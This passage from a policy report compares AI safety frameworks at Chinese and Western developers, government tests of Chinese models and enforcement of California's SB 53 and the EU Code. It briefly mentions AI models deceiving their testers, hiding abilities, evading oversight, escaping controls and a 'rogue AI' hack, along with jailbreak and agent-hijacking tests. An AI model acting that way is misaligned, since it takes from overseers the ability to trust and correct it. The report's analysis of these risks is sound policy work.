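This is the clearest case of substantive adoption by a Chinese developer, because a finding about a dangerous ability led it to delay a model's release. Few of the second-tier companies with published frameworks can cite a similar case. It also shows that a developer can delay a release without having a framework.

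The delay had limits, though. Z.ai had no published threshold, so outsiders could not tell which result would have led it to keep the weights private. The announcement was also good advertising for a model that security professionals might want to use. A two-week wait does little in the long run because, as NIST (2026) notes, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

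Z.ai may have taken the idea of a staged release from the American developers, but it left out the lasting restrictions. Those would have hurt its business, because it competes by giving away its model weights.

### Government tests of Chinese models

American officials have published more test results for some Chinese models than most Chinese developers have. CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation because anyone can download them.

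CAISI's early tests mostly compared general performance. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones, and MeriTalk reports that DeepSeek's did worse "across almost every benchmark". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists security among the areas where they lagged. That November, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated Moonshot's new model the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

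In July 2026 CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. GLM-5.2 also seemed better at resisting hijacking attempts when working as an agent. This is modest evidence that Z.ai had put some work into safeguards that its documents hardly describe.

Hacking has become a bigger concern since then. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models, which the testers didn't name, averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking a month earlier.

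A developer whose model scores low on ExploitBench has a fair reason to take fewer precautions. But a score of 32% may matter more for an open-weight model than for one behind a company's filters. Z.ai's next model doubled its predecessor's exploitation scores within two months, which suggests that developers won't have this reason for long.

The testers have an interest in the outcome, which gives them a reason to choose comparisons that make Chinese models look weak or dangerous. The Trump administration ordered the DeepSeek comparison, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, introduced it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment and recommended building an American alternative.

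CAISI's reports aren't uniformly hostile, however. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and it commented favourably on GLM-5.2's resistance to attack. British testers shared the work of evaluating Kimi K3. The results are probably reliable on the models' capabilities, but they provide little evidence of how carefully the developers tested the models before release.

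China's government institutes also test models. In 2025, CAICT examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code, which is close to what American developers measure in uplift studies. CAICT has since invited companies to register for its 2026 tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a separate state-led benchmark addresses more ordinary problems, such as data leaks and false answers.

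### Failure to spread, or a different route

One reading of this evidence is that Western safety practice mostly failed to spread to Chinese companies. Three of them promised frameworks but published none, and the large developers that never signed at Seoul have none either. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 40 policy documents in their original languages, which found that Chinese developers acknowledged dangerous-capability testing but had not systematically adopted it. Because the study used Chinese texts, its finding can't be explained by English-speaking researchers overlooking practices documented only in Chinese.

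The other reading is that the practice reached Chinese developers through Chinese institutions and is partly not public. A developer may give its results to a regulator or a state institute and publish nothing. A count of public documents would miss DeepSeek's reported tests, for example, and SemiAnalysis also allows that companies may have tested privately.

Both readings are partly right, but about different groups. The ideas have clearly reached Chinese standards bodies and researchers, who now discuss catastrophic misuse, loss of control and models that deceive their testers. There is much less evidence that they have reached companies. Private testing could explain why few results are public, but it doesn't explain why companies haven't published even a short statement of what they test for. Such a statement would reveal few secrets, and several second-tier developers elsewhere have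 written one.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers think Chinese companies rely too much on their government. They called deferring entirely to official guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. In their defence, Chinese companies already work under binding rules, including an assessment before launch, while American developers wrote voluntary frameworks partly because they had no legal requirements to follow. A company that obeys an active regulator may be safer than one that can weaken its own policy at will, as Anthropic and xAI did.

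That defence works for the harms that the rules cover. Chinese authorities can act quickly when they want to, and in early 2026 they restricted OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, at state companies and government agencies over data security. The defence is much weaker for biological weapons or loss of control, because the binding rules hardly deal with them, so a developer that waits for instructions will do little about those dangers.

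Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which is based on conversations around China's main AI conference. Several people there also argued that American limits on chip exports can undermine safety. That may be true of evaluations that need a lot of computing power, but developers don't need chips to write down a risk threshold.

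If these companies adopt safety practices mainly to comply with rules, new rules should change their conduct faster than any foreign example. In November 2026, China was preparing safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment and address the possibility of it escaping human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports gave no timetable.

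## What changed when publication became a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest AI developers. There is no clear sign that it led any second-tier developer to publish its first framework, and the companies it most clearly covers already had one. The new laws had more effect on the content of frameworks. xAI, for example, revised its framework twice in six months, first to comply with California's law and then to follow the European Union's code.

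These laws offer a rough test of why companies adopt safety practices. If second-tier developers mostly imitate the leaders, their frameworks should improve at scattered times, and companies the laws don't cover should improve too. If they mostly respond to legal requirements, the changes should come near legal deadlines, occur at the companies covered, and follow the wording of the law. The test is only rough because models also became much more capable in 2026, which gave every developer a reason to do more.

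### What each law requires

| Law | Start | Developers covered | Framework | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Model above 10^26 training operations and revenue above $500 million | Published | Optional, but the company must disclose its extent |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 | Model above 10^25 operations, or one the EU designates | Required by the Code, mainly for the regulator | Required by the Code, with exceptions |
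| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | Published | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Published | Required |

*California SB 53 September 2025* lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The company must also follow its framework, review it every year, and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

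A large developer must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk and their results by the day it releases a new frontier model. It can do so in a system card. A developer that passes the computing threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties begin at a tenth of California's computing threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the US think tank CSIS. The Act requires model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity, but only in general terms. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* explains that signing is voluntary, but signatories must develop and follow a safety framework. Companies that don't sign must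 show in another way that they comply with the Act.

California's law inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York's law has not yet taken effect and Illinois's is new, so nearly all the evidence so far comes from California and Europe.

### Frameworks before and after the deadlines

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five had published frameworks by February 2025, seven months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law.

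#### xAI

xAI shows the influence of the law most clearly. In August 2025 it called its policy a Risk Management Framework. On 30 December, two days before the law took effect, it changed the name to Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which is nearly the law's own term, and stated that the document complied with the law.

Parts of xAI's December text closely follow California's law, which requires companies to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". xAI named one American standard, one international standard and best practices from the Frontier Model Forum. It may have mentioned the Forum to meet this requirement, rather than because the Forum's advice changed its testing.

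California also requires companies to explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. xAI dealt with this mainly in one sentence, saying it reviews risks "like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". It didn't say who does the review or what result would stop the rollout.

Six months later, xAI rewrote the framework using the EU Code's terms. The company added harmful manipulation, which the Code covers but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. It also dropped the numerical thresholds that the Future of Life Institute had described as a step forward in December.

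Two weeks after that, xAI published a model card that describes Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold". xAI reported that the model scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 90.9% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. xAI may have an internal limit above those scores, but its June framework gives no number to compare them with. After the legal deadlines, xAI's framework covered more dangers but gave outsiders less basis for holding the company to account.

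xAI's reports became more timely. Grok 4's card appeared six weeks after the model, but Grok 4.5's is dated 14 July 2026, which xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives as the day the model entered the EU market. The law doesn't fully explain the improvement, because xAI had begun publishing cards regularly before Newsom signed it, but the law has since made it riskier to stop.

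#### Meta

Meta presented its first framework as a response to its Seoul pledge. It published the fuller version on 8 April 2026, the same day it launched Muse Spark. This was more than three months after California's deadline and almost four months before the EU could impose fines, so the launch explains the date better than either law does. The laws may still have influenced the contents. For example, Meta promises to review the framework at least once a year, as California requires.

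California's SB 53 also makes Meta's late reports look less careless. Meta described its safety work on Muse Spark on launch day, but its full report is dated 20 days later. The law requires only a summary by the release date, so a company can comply while outsiders wait weeks for the evidence.

#### Microsoft, Nvidia and the companies without frameworks

METR listed Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with frameworks in December 2025, so neither needed to write its first one for California. The Future of Life Institute credited five companies with new or fuller frameworks in July 2026, and neither was among them. But the institute doesn't grade either company, so it could have missed a revision.

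In 2026, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluate their models before release, although no law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI had done so earlier. According to CSIS, federal concern had grown after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April because of the model's hacking ability. Government pressure may therefore explain the new agreements better than imitation does.

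The six Seoul signatories that had published nothing by December 2025, including Inflection, appear to have published nothing in 2026 either. They may fall below California's thresholds. If so, this is what we would expect if companies publish because the law requires it. The evidence is weak, though, because the six had also published nothing before the law existed.

### Who signed the EU Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. According to CryptoRank, a news aggregator, xAI called other parts of the Act and Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright rules were overreaching.

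xAI chose the safety chapter even though its framework was among the weakest. The chapter lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so xAI could sign without agreeing to a particular limit. The copyright chapter could have restricted the data xAI used for training, a more immediate burden.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. In July 2025 its policy chief argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, including its requirements on evaluation and risk reduction.

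xAI signed the Code's safety chapter and later added harmful manipulation to its framework, crediting the Code for the term. Meta did not sign, and the Muse Spark report covers only chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control as catastrophic risks. We would expect this difference if the Code itself shaped frameworks, but this is only one pair of companies, and Meta may have left out manipulation for other reasons.

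Mistral signed the whole Code but still had no public framework in mid-2026. This isn't necessarily a breach, because signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The safety chapter also applies only to a company's most powerful models. Brookings considers California stricter on this point because the state requires companies to post their frameworks publicly.

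Mistral may therefore have a detailed framework that only regulators have seen, or it may not have one. If it has one, the EU achieved something that the Seoul pledge did not, and a count of public documents would miss it. Mistral would still not have kept its Seoul promise, which was to publish a framework.

### How the law spread the leaders' practices

California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public. Stelling and colleagues note that company frameworks serve as a source and point of reference for legislation.

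California's law seems to require the parts of the leaders' frameworks that other companies had copied most. Five elements on METR's list were in at least six of the nine second-tier frameworks and are also subjects that the law requires frameworks to cover: safeguards, oversight, updates, protection of weights and capability thresholds. The law doesn't require a framework to describe full elicitation or conditions for halting development, the two elements that the fewest second-tier developers had adopted. It requires companies to review test results when deciding on a release, but not to say which results would prevent one.

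Europe's Code also resembles existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's safety measures with companies' public documents and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment.

METR (2025) shows how later companies can adopt leading developers' ideas through the law. METR's free template already drew on the leaders' policies through its list of common elements, and in November 2025 METR added SB 53 to the template's sources.

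If practices spread this way, imitation and compulsion are compatible explanations. The leaders showed that a framework was possible, legislators required one, and other companies then had to write one or keep the one they had. The leaders had a reason to support the requirement, because it makes competitors bear some of the same costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that it balanced strong safety practices with flexibility and exempted smaller companies from unnecessary burdens.

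Leading developers were not the only source of these rules. CSIS argues that company policies, state laws and the EU Code developed together, and that many of the same experts, companies and campaign groups were involved in each. The 10^26 threshold, for example, came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. California also added duties that not all companies had accepted voluntarily, such as reporting serious incidents and giving the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

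The law made leading developers write new documents too. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

### Whether the law fixes a weak standard

Writing existing practice into law can also preserve its weaknesses. SB 53 requires a company to have thresholds but doesn't specify where to set them. Two companies could both comply even if one would restrict a model that the other would release without extra safeguards.

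Some of this weakness came from negotiation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. They added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. A California Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

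The law could even encourage companies to promise less. A company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. xAI removed its numerical thresholds in June 2026, which fits this theory, but it had also abandoned an earlier set of example limits before the law passed. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment two months after the law took effect but gave competition as its main reason. The incentive to be vague is plausible, but little direct evidence shows that companies acted on it.

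METR doesn't believe that its own template for satisfying the rules is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Future of Life Institute similarly found that companies' new and updated frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

Still, a weak legal duty is stronger than a voluntary promise in some respects. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework. A large developer that weakens its framework must also publish its reasons, which makes it harder to do so quietly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

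Legislators can also add requirements later. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, and Illinois has already gone further by requiring outside assessment. In November 2026, California announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards specify what a good test looks like, they could fix the weakness that SB 53 copied from industry.

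### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 was against a leading developer, OpenAI. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused it of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. According to The Midas Project, the framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI had not put them in place.

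OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work this way, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

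This dispute could not have had legal consequences under a voluntary framework. It also shows why vague wording is useful to a company, since OpenAI's defence depended partly on how to interpret a sentence it had written. California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties under the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough that it must publish a framework. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it has had that power only since August 2026 and has announced no such fines.

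Detecting violations may be harder than punishing them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This gap is serious because Short and Toffel found that close monitoring made companies more likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that the Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

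The law also did not cover the most serious incidents of summer 2026. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this gap a mistake. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also count, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

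Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Both will be anonymous, so readers may learn that a developer had a serious failure without learning which one.

### Thresholds based on computing power

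California's threshold may also miss many of the most important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by its abilities. A company that trained efficiently enough could therefore release the most capable model in the world without a legal duty to publish a safety report on it. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a second-tier developer with less interest in safety might not. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build models with the same dangerous abilities, so more of them could do so while staying below the law's threshold.

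Outsiders can't easily tell which models are covered, either. Brookings wrote that no existing model met the threshold, while CSIS cited estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that put three above it in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Kaplan wrote in the same Anthropic article that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. If a developer publishes no safety report, outsiders may not know whether it broke the law or had no duty to publish one.

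The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and its AI Office can designate a smaller one that poses similar risks. California has no such power, but by 1 January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the danger better, but a developer might not know that the law applied until it had trained and tested the model. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this.
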